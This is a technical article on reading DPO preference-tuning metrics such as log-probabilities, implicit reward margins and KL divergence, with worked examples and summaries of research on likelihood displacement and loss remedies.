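# Monitoring log-probabilities, implicit reward margins and KL divergence during preference tuning

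## Preference tuning and the numbers a training run reports

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses and a label for the response that a person or another model preferred. Developers use preference tuning to make models that already write fluently more helpful, safer or better at following instructions. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known method that works directly on such comparisons in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The method, called DPO, is still widely used, and Sasaki and Sato (2026) still describe it as a dominant paradigm in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*.

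A DPO run reports a loss, which should fall, and a margin between preferred and dispreferred responses, which should grow. Both can move in the right direction while the model's outputs get worse. Catching this early requires knowing what each number measures and on which text.

### Pairs, probabilities and the reference model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to work with, so practitioners take logarithms and add. The result is the sequence log-probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

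$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the model. The sum is never positive, and it tends to be lower for longer responses because they contribute more terms. If the sum drops by 1, the response is about 2.7 times less likely.

Preference tuning normally follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example responses by raising their log-probability. In Rafailov and colleagues' recipe, the fine-tuned model then produces two responses to each prompt, and human labellers pick the one they prefer, called the chosen response. The other is called the rejected response. Many teams skip the sampling and reuse a public dataset, whose responses may come from quite different models. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that these teams first fine-tune on the chosen responses, to bring the model's responses closer to those in the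 dataset.

A frozen copy of the fine-tuned checkpoint also serves as the reference model, against which DPO measures every change in the model being trained.

### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the objective of an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, developers first train a separate reward model to score responses, then tune the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from the reference:

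$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right]$$

The second term is a KL divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalises this movement. The problem has an exact solution, in which each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divided by a normalising constant $Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, so the solution had seemed of little practical use.

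Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \left[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

They then put this reward into the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, under which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses and cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no reward model and no sampling. With $y_w$ for the chosen response, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, the loss on one pair is

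$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\hat{r}_w - \hat{r}_l\right), \qquad \hat{r}_i = \beta \left[\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)\right]$$

where $i$ stands for $w$ or $l$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The terms $\hat{r}_w$ and $\hat{r}_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. A response's implicit reward is its log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model, with the difference multiplied by $\beta$. The implicit reward margin, $m$, is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. Training usually begins with the model equal to its reference, so every margin starts at 0 and the loss starts at $\log 2$, or about 0.693.

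Each update pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, with a weight of $\sigma(-m)$, so pairs lose influence once the model separates them well. Rafailov and colleagues thought this weight important, and a baseline without it, which just raised one log-probability and lowered the other, answered summarisation prompts by repeating the word "when". Sasaki and Sato trained small GPT-2 models on 1,000 pairs and added up the weight that each pair received. The top tenth of pairs held about 11% of the total early on and 40–44% after 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). By then, a mean over the whole dataset mostly describes pairs that have little influence on the updates.

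Beta is easy to misread because it is a multiplier in the loss, yet raising it tends to limit how far the model moves from the reference. To reach a margin of 3 with $\beta = 0.1$, the two log-probability changes must differ by 30. With $\beta = 0.5$ they need to differ by only 6, so the loss flattens sooner and the model has less reason to move further. Margins from runs with different betas are therefore not comparable. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats beta as fixing the final distance from the reference, which holds for the ideal solution. On a finite set of pairs, however, $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ has no minimum at any finite margin, so a model that can separate the pairs can keep lowering the loss by moving further away.

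### One pair, worked through

Many practitioners run DPO with TRL, Hugging Face's training library, which logs metrics every ten steps by default. The *DPO Trainer* documentation lists these metrics. The table shows the main ones for a single invented preference pair with $\beta = 0.1$, before the first update and later in training.

| Quantity | Name in the TRL log | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
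| Log-probability of the chosen response | `logps/chosen` | −120 | −130 |
| Log-probability of the rejected response | `logps/rejected` | −110 | −150 |
| Implicit reward, chosen | `rewards/chosen` | 0 | −1 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | `rewards/rejected` | 0 | −4 |
| Implicit reward margin | `rewards/margins` | 0 | 3 |
| Reward accuracy | `rewards/accuracies` | 0 | 1 |
| DPO loss | `loss` | 0.693 | 0.049 |

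The chosen response's log-probability has changed by −10, and multiplying this by 0.1 gives an implicit reward of −1. The rejected response's log-probability has changed by −40, which gives an implicit reward of −4. The margin is $-1 - (-4) = 3$, and $\log(1 + e^{-3})$ is about 0.049. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, so for one pair it can only be 0 or 1. Here it was 0 at first, because a tie does not count, and is now 1.

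In this pair, the chosen response has become $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less likely than it was before training. The margin grew only because the rejected response's likelihood fell by an even larger factor, yet the pair counts as a success by loss, margin and accuracy.

The loss would be the same if training had gone the way most people imagine, with the chosen response rising to a log-probability of −90 and the rejected one staying at −110. The implicit rewards would then be 3 and 0, the margin 3, and the loss 0.049. DPO's loss depends on the difference between the two responses' changes in log-probability, so any shift common to both cancels. Any probability that the two stored responses lose must go to other text, and the loss does not depend on which text.

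A figure as large as 22,000 can come from small changes per token, compounded over a long response. If the chosen response is 100 tokens long, its mean log-probability per token has fallen from −1.2 to −1.3, and the typical probability of a token from about 0.30 to 0.27. Whether a fall of this size does harm depends on what the model now writes instead.

The invented pair is not unusual. Hugging Face notes that DPO typically widens the margin by suppressing rejected responses, and Lambert describes the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses falling together. *BPO* (2025) reports that the chosen reward declined throughout training under DPO and all the existing variants it compared. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the chosen responses' log-probability falls along with the loss.

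Hugging Face defines `logps/chosen` as the average log-probability assigned "to the tokens in the chosen completion", which could be read as a mean per token. The loss, however, uses sums over tokens, as the sample code in Hugging Face's *Training customization* guide shows. The size of the logged values usually shows which one is reported, since values in the negative hundreds can hardly be means per token.

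The word "reward" can also mislead. In a forum thread, *DPO - Metric Interpretation*, a newcomer saw `rewards/chosen` rise to 15 and `rewards/rejected` fall to −35 and asked what the numbers meant, since they clearly weren't probabilities. A reply explained that they are scaled changes in log-probability. No person or separate model had assigned them as scores. If that run used the default beta of 0.1, the chosen responses had gained 150 in log-probability on average and the rejected ones had lost 350.

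Reward accuracy can be misread in a similar way, because it compares how much the two responses' log-probabilities have changed since the start of training, not the log-probabilities themselves. If the rejected response in the table had fallen only to −125, the implicit rewards would be −1 for the chosen response and −1.5 for the rejected one. Accuracy would still be 1, even though the model would give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. A separate metric, ranking accuracy, measures the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one, but TRL's list does not include it.

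### Stored pairs and the model's own samples

DPO is usually offline. It trains on preference pairs collected before the run starts, and the model generates no responses during training. In online reinforcement learning, the current model generates responses to a batch of prompts, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The updated model then generates responses to the next batch.

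This difference affects what monitoring can detect. If a model begins to repeat itself during an online run, the repetition appears in its training data, where the reward model may give it a lower score and an engineer can read it. In an offline run, the same repetition does not appear in anything the run computes.

Iterative and online versions of DPO lie between the two, using the current model to generate fresh responses for new pairs. According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), these methods can expose ranking failures that are less visible in fixed comparisons, but they are still limited to the responses the model generates.

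*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), another survey, summarises an experiment by Tang and colleagues that compared online and offline training using the same loss, IPO, a close relative of DPO. A judge preferred the online models' output more often (a higher win rate). The offline models were better at telling the chosen response from the rejected one but worse at writing responses, and larger models did not close the gap. Tang and colleagues attributed the online advantage largely to the wider coverage of data from the model itself. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) reports controlled experiments in which a key factor was instead the explicit preference model that iterative methods train along the way. Under either explanation, a model can be better at telling chosen responses from rejected ones and still be worse at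 writing them, and a DPO log measures the first of these skills.

### What broken output looks like

Degenerate output is text that is broken regardless of the prompt. A dull or mistaken answer does not count, because a reader would need to know the question to find fault with it.

An older version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page said that a rising reward margin "indicates that the model is improving", but its sample answer from a small DPO-trained model, Qwen2-0.5B, contained a repetition loop. Asked what Hugging Face is, the model began the same sentence about "a platform that allows users to access" machine learning resources three times. The page showed no answer from before training, so the loop may have predated the DPO run. The current version has neither the claim nor the sample.

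Models finish a response by producing a special end-of-sequence token. If that token's probability drops at the point where the answer is complete, the text runs on, often until it hits a length limit. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 912 pairs of very short replies for therapy dialogues with autistic children. DPO shifted the end-of-sequence probabilities, and the shift correlated with overlong outputs and repetition. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a related problem, in which leaving formatting and termination tokens in the DPO loss could cause repetition at the end of a response or an abrupt ending. Meta's engineers suspected that this happened because the tokens occur in both responses of a pair, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once. They excluded the tokens from the loss and added a term, with a coefficient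 of 0.2, that rewards keeping the chosen responses likely.

*Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), the technical report on a family of Hebrew models, describes a model that switched languages during testing. When it received a long web-search result in a language other than the prompt's, it continued in the language of the result. The developers used preference tuning to fix this. They sampled answers with an added instruction to reply in Hebrew (or English), then deleted the instruction from the stored pairs. Preference tuning can also make language switching worse. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) reports that a word-level score for staying in the right language fell after preference tuning, and offers an explanation but does not test it.

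### Two kinds of metric, and what a warning has to do

All the quantities in the table above are fixed-pair metrics, numbers computed only on the stored responses of a preference dataset. The entropy and token accuracy that TRL also logs for DPO are fixed-pair metrics too. Using a held-out set of pairs only changes which stored responses the run scores.

Sampled-output metrics are computed from text that the current checkpoint generates. Examples are the share of responses that reach the length limit, a count of repeated phrases, the detected language and the win rate against a baseline. Generating the text takes time, and the results vary with the prompts and sampling settings. TRL's DPO trainer lists none of these among its standard metrics. Its hook for custom evaluation metrics receives the model's scores and the correct tokens for the evaluation data, so it works only on stored text.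 An engineer can generate samples in a callback, which is code that the trainer runs at set points.

Either kind of metric might give a useful warning if it meets three conditions. First, it must change before output quality falls, with a lead longer than the interval between checks. Otherwise it only confirms damage that a reader of the outputs could already see. Second, it must not trigger a warning in healthy runs. The falling chosen reward may not meet this condition, because *BPO* found the fall under every existing variant it compared, and a warning that appears in nearly every run gives no reason to stop any particular one. Third, it must respond to the failure in question. For example, a language detector will miss a loop written in the right language, and a repetition counter will miss a fluent English answer to a Hebrew prompt.

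A signal that moves early in one collapsed run may also move in runs that end well. To find out how often it does, someone has to log the signal in healthy runs too and read what both kinds of model wrote.

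## Falling log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses

During DPO training, the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair often fall while the loss improves. Sasaki and Sato recorded a long example of this with GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters). They trained it on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons between assistant replies, and averaged the sequence log-probabilities over those pairs.

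| Epoch | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

Between epochs 1 and 1,000, the average log-probability fell by 61 for the chosen responses and by 178 for the rejected ones, so the gap kept widening. Practical runs use far less training than a thousand passes over 100 pairs, and we can't tell from these numbers alone whether the model's writing got worse.

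### How one update can lower both responses

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities, so both log-probabilities can fall while the loss decreases. Training often lowers both because they depend on the same model parameters.

Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, meaning the direction in which a change of parameters raises it fastest, and let $g_l$ be the same for the rejected response. A DPO step on one pair moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$. If the step is small, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

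$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle, \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \propto \langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \|g_l\|^2$$

The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle$ measures how much the two gradients overlap. Subtracting the rejected response's change in log-probability from the chosen response's gives $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so a small enough step cannot narrow the gap between them. The chosen response's log-probability still falls whenever the inner product is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$.

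Suppose a model had only two parameters, with $g_w = (2, 1)$ and $g_l = (4, -1)$. The overlap is 7, $\|g_w\|^2$ is 5 and $\|g_l\|^2$ is 17. The chosen response's log-probability changes by −2 units and the rejected one's by −10, so the gap grows by 8. Both gradients point strongly along the first parameter, so pushing the rejected response down also lowers the chosen one. The chosen response can fall in this way only if the rejected response has the larger gradient, which is more likely when the rejected response is longer, because each token adds a term to the gradient.

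Chosen and rejected responses also tend to open with the same words. Sasaki and Sato point out that the contributions of these shared tokens cancel in $g_w - g_l$. For a representative pair, more than 90% of the entries in this difference were close to zero in all five models they measured, from 124 million to 9 billion parameters, compared with 4% to 20% of the entries in the gradient of the chosen response alone. Training on a pair therefore doesn't directly raise the probability of its shared opening, which can fall as a side effect of changes to the words that follow.

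In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) describe another asymmetry, which comes from the logarithm. They consider a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Raising the chosen response's probability to 1 would add only 0.92 to the gap in log-probability. Cutting the rejected response's probability from 0.1 to 0.005 adds 3, and its log-probability can keep falling without limit. The loss can therefore approach its minimum of zero through the rejected response alone, at any chosen probability above zero. Long responses have more room to rise because their log-probabilities start in the negative hundreds, but these still can't exceed 0 and have no lower limit.

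### The argument that a fall is expected

One school of thought treats the falling chosen curve as normal. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, gave their analysis the heading "Likelihoods should decrease when using DPO". It starts from the average implicit reward over responses that the reference model itself would write:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right]$$

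The divergence on the right is the forward KL, which averages over the reference model's samples. The penalty in DPO's starting objective is instead the reverse KL, which averages over the trained model's samples. Forward KL is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. So once training has changed the model's distribution at all, the model gives the reference model's samples a lower average log-probability than the reference model does, and its average implicit reward on those samples is negative.

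Many teams fine-tune on the chosen responses before DPO and use the result as the reference model. If that model has learned to produce similar responses, the chosen responses behave like its own samples. Their mean implicit reward is then roughly $-\beta$ times the forward KL, a product that cannot be positive.

A slightly more general identity shows how much depends on this premise. If $p_w$ is the distribution from which the chosen responses come, then

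$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}\left[p_w \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left[p_w \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right]$$

The first term on the right is the distance between the chosen responses and the reference model. It stays fixed during DPO and is the most that the chosen responses' average log-probability can rise. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO shrinks this distance towards zero. Without that fine-tuning, the distance may be large, and DPO can then raise the chosen responses' log-probability by moving the model closer to them.

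An experiment by Rafailov and colleagues fits this account. They trained Pythia 2.8B, an openly available model, to summarise Reddit posts. When they fine-tuned first, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses fell as the margin between them grew. Without fine-tuning, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the reward for chosen responses stayed above zero.

The premise also fails in other common situations. A team may start from a public chat model whose developers fine-tuned it on quite different answers. Or the reference model may have generated both responses in each pair, with a judge picking the better one. In that case, the identity constrains only the average over chosen and rejected responses together, so the log-probabilities of chosen responses could rise while those of rejected responses fall. The identity also concerns the average over all text the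 reference model might produce, whereas a training log averages over the stored training set. A model can memorise that set and raise its probability while the average over fresh samples falls.

Even where the premise holds, the argument offers limited reassurance. It applies to every model that differs from its reference, so log-probabilities can fall whether the model's writing improves or breaks down, and it gives no basis for judging how large a fall is normal. Rafailov and colleagues warn that DPO lowers the likelihood of all the data in favour of extrapolated responses, which could cause overfitting. The argument also doesn't explain the GPT-2 run, in which Sasaki and Sato used the public checkpoint as both starting point and reference. They did not fine-tune it on the chosen responses first, yet the log-probabilities of those responses still fell.

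### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, coined the term "likelihood displacement" and asked which responses gain the probability that the chosen response loses. They call displacement benign when those responses are as good as the chosen one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic when they are substantially worse.

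They reduced the experiment to one prompt and one-token answers to rule out complicated causes. Each prompt came from the Persona dataset and contains a statement, and the model answers whether it agrees. They fine-tuned three models on the chosen answers for one epoch, then ran DPO on a single randomly picked prompt. The table gives the chosen token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

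| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Similar tokens that gained | Opposed or different tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | yes | none notable |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | No (with a leading space) | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | yes | none notable |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no | yes, Yeah |
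| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes | none notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure | Maybe, No, Never |

The largest fall in the table, in which the probability of Llama-3-8B's "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because the notable gains went to other spellings of the same word, such as a lower-case version. The probability of Gemma-2B's "No" fell by only 0.21, but "yes" was among the tokens that gained. A threshold on the size of the fall would have stopped the Llama-3-8B run but not the Gemma-2B run.

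Razin and colleagues found similar behaviour when they replaced DPO with IPO, and when they used base models with no prior fine-tuning. Long responses, large datasets and prior fine-tuning may all make displacement worse, but none of them is necessary for it.

Their explanation for the opposite meanings starts at the model's last layer, which stores a vector $W_z$ for every token $z$. The model scores each candidate for the next token by the inner product of $W_z$ with a hidden vector that summarises the text so far. Training on one pair of single-token answers changes the log-probability of any other token $z$ in proportion to

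$$\langle W_z, \; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

plus an amount that is the same for all these tokens. If the chosen and rejected tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction removes most of what they have in common.

An invented example with two dimensions shows the effect. The first dimension runs from disagreement (−1) to agreement (+1), and the second from words about time (−1) to plain answers (+1). "No" is then (−1, 1), "Never" is (−1, −1) and "Yes" is (1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, 2), because the disagreement they share cancels. "Yes" and "No" both have an inner product of 2 with this difference, so training on the pair teaches the model to give a plain answer but not which one.

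### The CHES score

For longer responses, the hidden vectors matter as well. Razin and colleagues derived a score from them, the centered hidden embedding similarity or CHES:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h_{w,k}, \; \sum_{k'} h_{l,k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h_{w,k} \Big\|^2$$

Here $h_{w,k}$ is the hidden vector from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen response, and $h_{l,k'}$ is the corresponding vector for the $k'$-th token of the rejected response. The formula has the same form as the condition for the chosen response's log-probability to fall, $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle > \|g_w\|^2$, but with summed hidden vectors in place of gradients. A high score means the two responses overlap strongly by this measure, so training on the pair should lower the chosen response's log-probability more. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over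 the dataset and no training.

The derivation treats the hidden vectors as if training could set each one freely, assumes a very small learning rate, and sets to 1 a group of coefficients that were mostly positive in practice. Because of these simplifications, Razin and colleagues tested the score on real data. From UltraFeedback, a large public dataset of responses rated by GPT-4, they took groups of 512 pairs at five levels of CHES score and trained on each group separately. For every model, the higher a group's score, the greater the displacement. The log-probabilities of chosen responses fell sharply in the high-scoring groups and rose in the low-scoring ones. Two simpler measures, the edit distance between the texts and the similarity of their final hidden vectors, did not predict the fall.

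Raw CHES scores partly reflect length. Hidden vectors of different responses almost always have a positive inner product, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms to the first part of the formula. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often the longer one. Razin and colleagues used a length-adjusted version of the score to filter data.

### When training on refusals produced compliance

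The same group then looked for displacement in a realistic safety task. The chat models Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refused many harmful requests, and the group tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt from the benchmark SORRY-Bench, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. A refusal was chosen over a non-refusal, and when both responses had the same label, a reward model picked the chosen one.

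DPO instead made the models refuse less often. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4% of the training prompts before DPO and 33.4% afterwards, and Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals dropped by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The models were already fairly cautious, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses in the preference pair were refusals. Training then raised the probability of one refusal relative to a similar one, much as it had with "No" and "Never", and probability moved towards answers that complied.

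Razin and colleagues compared several ways of preventing this. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates well above their starting point. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate dropped again with larger shares. Adding a likelihood term like the one Meta used for Llama 3 also stopped the drop but raised refusals less than filtering did. Training on a separate set of human-labelled responses also avoided the problem and raised the chosen log-probability.

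In this task, the chosen log-probability fell when training harmed the model and rose in a healthy run. The pairs were unusual, though, because so many contained two versions of the same answer, and almost any response other than a refusal was a failure. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement there may often be benign. They also found it hard to say in general which kinds of response gain probability. The damaged models wrote ordinary, compliant answers, so checks for repeated phrases or abrupt endings would have missed the failure. A fall in the chosen log-probability could have prompted someone to investigate, but they would have had to read or classify new responses to find out what had replaced the refusals.

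### Summed and per-token log-probabilities

Sums and means per token can move in opposite directions. Suppose that a dataset has just two chosen responses.

| Chosen response | Tokens | Change in summed log-probability | Change per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | +6 | +0.30 |
| Long | 400 | −20 | −0.05 |
| Mean of the two responses | | −7 | +0.125 |

For the same model and text, the summed curve shows displacement while the per-token curve shows improvement. "Per token" is also ambiguous. Dividing the total change of −14 by all 420 tokens gives long responses more weight and yields −0.033, a decrease.

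Length also affects the comparison between chosen and rejected responses. In the invented pair from the previous section, the chosen response's log-probability fell by 10 and the rejected response's by 40. If the responses have 100 and 400 tokens respectively, both log-probabilities fell by an average of 0.1 per token. DPO still treats the pair as well separated because it compares total log-probabilities.

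Both summed and per-token mean log-probabilities are valid. Sums explain the loss, while means make it easier to compare responses of different lengths. Logging both, along with the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, removes most of the confusion.

The mean log-probability can still hide a large change in a single token. If one token in a 100-token response drops from a probability of 0.3 to 0.0001, the summed log-probability falls by 8 but the mean by only 0.08. Such a drop in the end-of-sequence token can make a model keep generating past the end of its answer. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) addresses this problem for rejected responses by computing the 10th percentile of token probabilities as well as the mean. An engineer could log the same statistic for chosen responses.

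### Remedies that hold up the chosen likelihood

Several methods change the loss so that the chosen response cannot fall so easily. The simplest adds a likelihood term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The total upward push on the chosen log-probability then has a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-m) + \alpha$, where $m$ is the implicit reward margin. Cho and colleagues point out that with common settings of $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the added term outweighs DPO's own push by at least a factor of 10. This factor grows during training because $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks while $\alpha$ stays constant, and it exceeds 200 at a margin of 3. By then the run is mostly supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, with the associated risk of overfitting.

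DPO-Positive, a method by Pal and colleagues that Cho and colleagues also analysed, applies a penalty only when the chosen response drops below its reference likelihood. It replaces the margin in the loss with

$$m - \lambda \max(0, -\hat{r}_w)$$

where $\hat{r}_w$ is the chosen response's implicit reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength. For the same invented pair, with its margin of 3 and chosen reward of −1, setting $\lambda = 5$ lowers the adjusted margin to −2 and raises the loss from 0.049 to 2.13. A pair that had counted as a success now calls for a large correction.

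Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the loss can be reduced by making the rejected response less likely. In the loss, it replaces that response's probability under the trained model with a weighted average of its probabilities under the trained and reference models. This average cannot reach zero, even if the trained model's probability does. They proved that, for a single pair and a loss that falls at every step, the chosen response's probability cannot drop below a fixed fraction of its starting value. With equal weights this fraction is one half, so the log-probability can fall by at most 0.69.

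Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. Under plain DPO, both log-probabilities fell, with the rejected one falling faster. The other three methods raised the chosen log-probability and lowered the rejected one. The likelihood term had the largest effect, pushing the probability of the chosen responses towards 1 and moving the model far from its reference, while DPO-Positive and Bounded-DPO kept it close.

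Mouiche and Bahi instead weaken the push on a rejected response once it is already very unlikely. Pushing it down further, they argue, teaches the model little and drives probability onto the tokens it already favours, an outcome known as the squeezing effect. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate

$$g = \sigma\left(a\,[s - \tau]\right)$$

where $s$ is either the typical probability of the response's tokens or the lower-tail statistic, $\tau$ is a threshold and $a$ controls how sharply the gate closes. The gate has a second effect. Since it holds the margin down, the loss takes longer to flatten and keeps pushing the chosen response up.

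On Pythia-410M with HH-RLHF pairs, plain DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 11.9, while Gate-DPO raised it by 1.2 or 1.3, depending on the statistic. The gated runs had smaller margins, at 8.5 to 8.9 compared with 14.5 for DPO. The log-probability of stored responses unrelated to the prompt fell by 27.6 under DPO and by 1.4 to 3.9 with the gate.

The remedy was not always necessary. In the same experiments, plain DPO barely changed the log-probabilities of LLaMA-7B's chosen responses on HH-RLHF (−0.06) and raised them by 1.13 on UltraFeedback, but it lowered Qwen1.5-7B's by 6.24 on HH-RLHF. The fall is common but depends on the model and the data, so a baseline from one setup may not apply to another.

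### Whether the outputs improve too

All these methods can raise the log-probability of chosen responses, but the evidence that they improve what the model writes is weaker. Cho and colleagues used two benchmarks to test models trained with each loss: IFEval, which checks whether responses follow explicit instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The scores are percentages.

| Training loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
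|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO scored highest in every column, but the other two remedies each scored below plain DPO in one column. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance. They also recorded the likelihood curves in the small 100-epoch experiment and the scores in separate runs, which makes it hard to attribute higher scores to changes in the curves. Despite its effect on the curves, plain DPO improved the 0.5B model's IFEval score from 23.03 after fine-tuning to 25.25.

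For Gate-DPO, two judge models compared responses from gated and ungated versions. The gated versions' win rates ranged from 52.0% to 68.7% across all 32 combinations of judge, model, loss and gate. The comparisons used 30 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points if each prompt counts once. The 32 results also share prompts and models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 32 independent tests. Mouiche and Bahi describe the results as initial evidence and leave human judgements and standard benchmarks to future work.

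A larger study suggests caution about ranking runs by their likelihood curves at all. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code and solve mathematics problems. At each size, they changed only which model had written the rejected responses, keeping the prompts, chosen responses, starting checkpoint and training settings the same. Models became better at coding when the rejected responses came from smaller models than when they were the model's own failed attempts. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the success rate on held-out coding problems was 59.7% with failed attempts from its original version and 63.3% with those from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

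This pattern broadly fits Razin and colleagues' advice to use clearly distinct pairs, since a model's own failures are often near misses. But difference alone was not enough, because when Cai and colleagues used gibberish of matching length as the rejected responses, the three larger models did little better than with continued fine-tuning on the chosen responses. They also checked whether the training logs could have identified the better source of rejected responses, but neither the likelihood trajectories nor the reward margins gave the same ranking as the coding tests.

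## Growing implicit reward margins

The DPO loss on a pair depends only on the implicit reward margin, so the margin rises in almost any run that is fitting its training pairs. A rising margin is therefore little evidence about the text the model now writes. In several cases, including Cai and colleagues' coding experiments, margins were a poor guide to output quality.

### Two changes in one number

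A margin of 3 can come from implicit rewards of +1 for the chosen response and −2 for the rejected one, or from rewards of −10 and −13. With $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen response's log-probability has risen by 10 in the first case and fallen by 100 in the second, but both pairs have the same loss and get the same weight in the next update.

Two real runs can differ in this way too. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained InternVL3, an openly available family of models that answer questions about images, on about 320,000 in-house preference pairs. Their method, ACPO, weakens the push on rejected responses once the margin reaches a target. The table gives approximate rewards late in training and the 14-billion-parameter model's score on the POPE benchmark, which tests whether a model claims to see objects that are not in the picture.

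| Method | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Margin | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +2 | −25 | 27 | 86.89 |
| ACPO | +10 | −20 | 30 | 89.22 |

Before preference tuning the model scored 88.48, so DPO lowered the score and ACPO raised it slightly. A third method, DPO-Shift, kept more of the chosen reward than DPO and scored 89.00. Like DPO, it ended with a margin near 27, so the margin alone does not distinguish the two runs.

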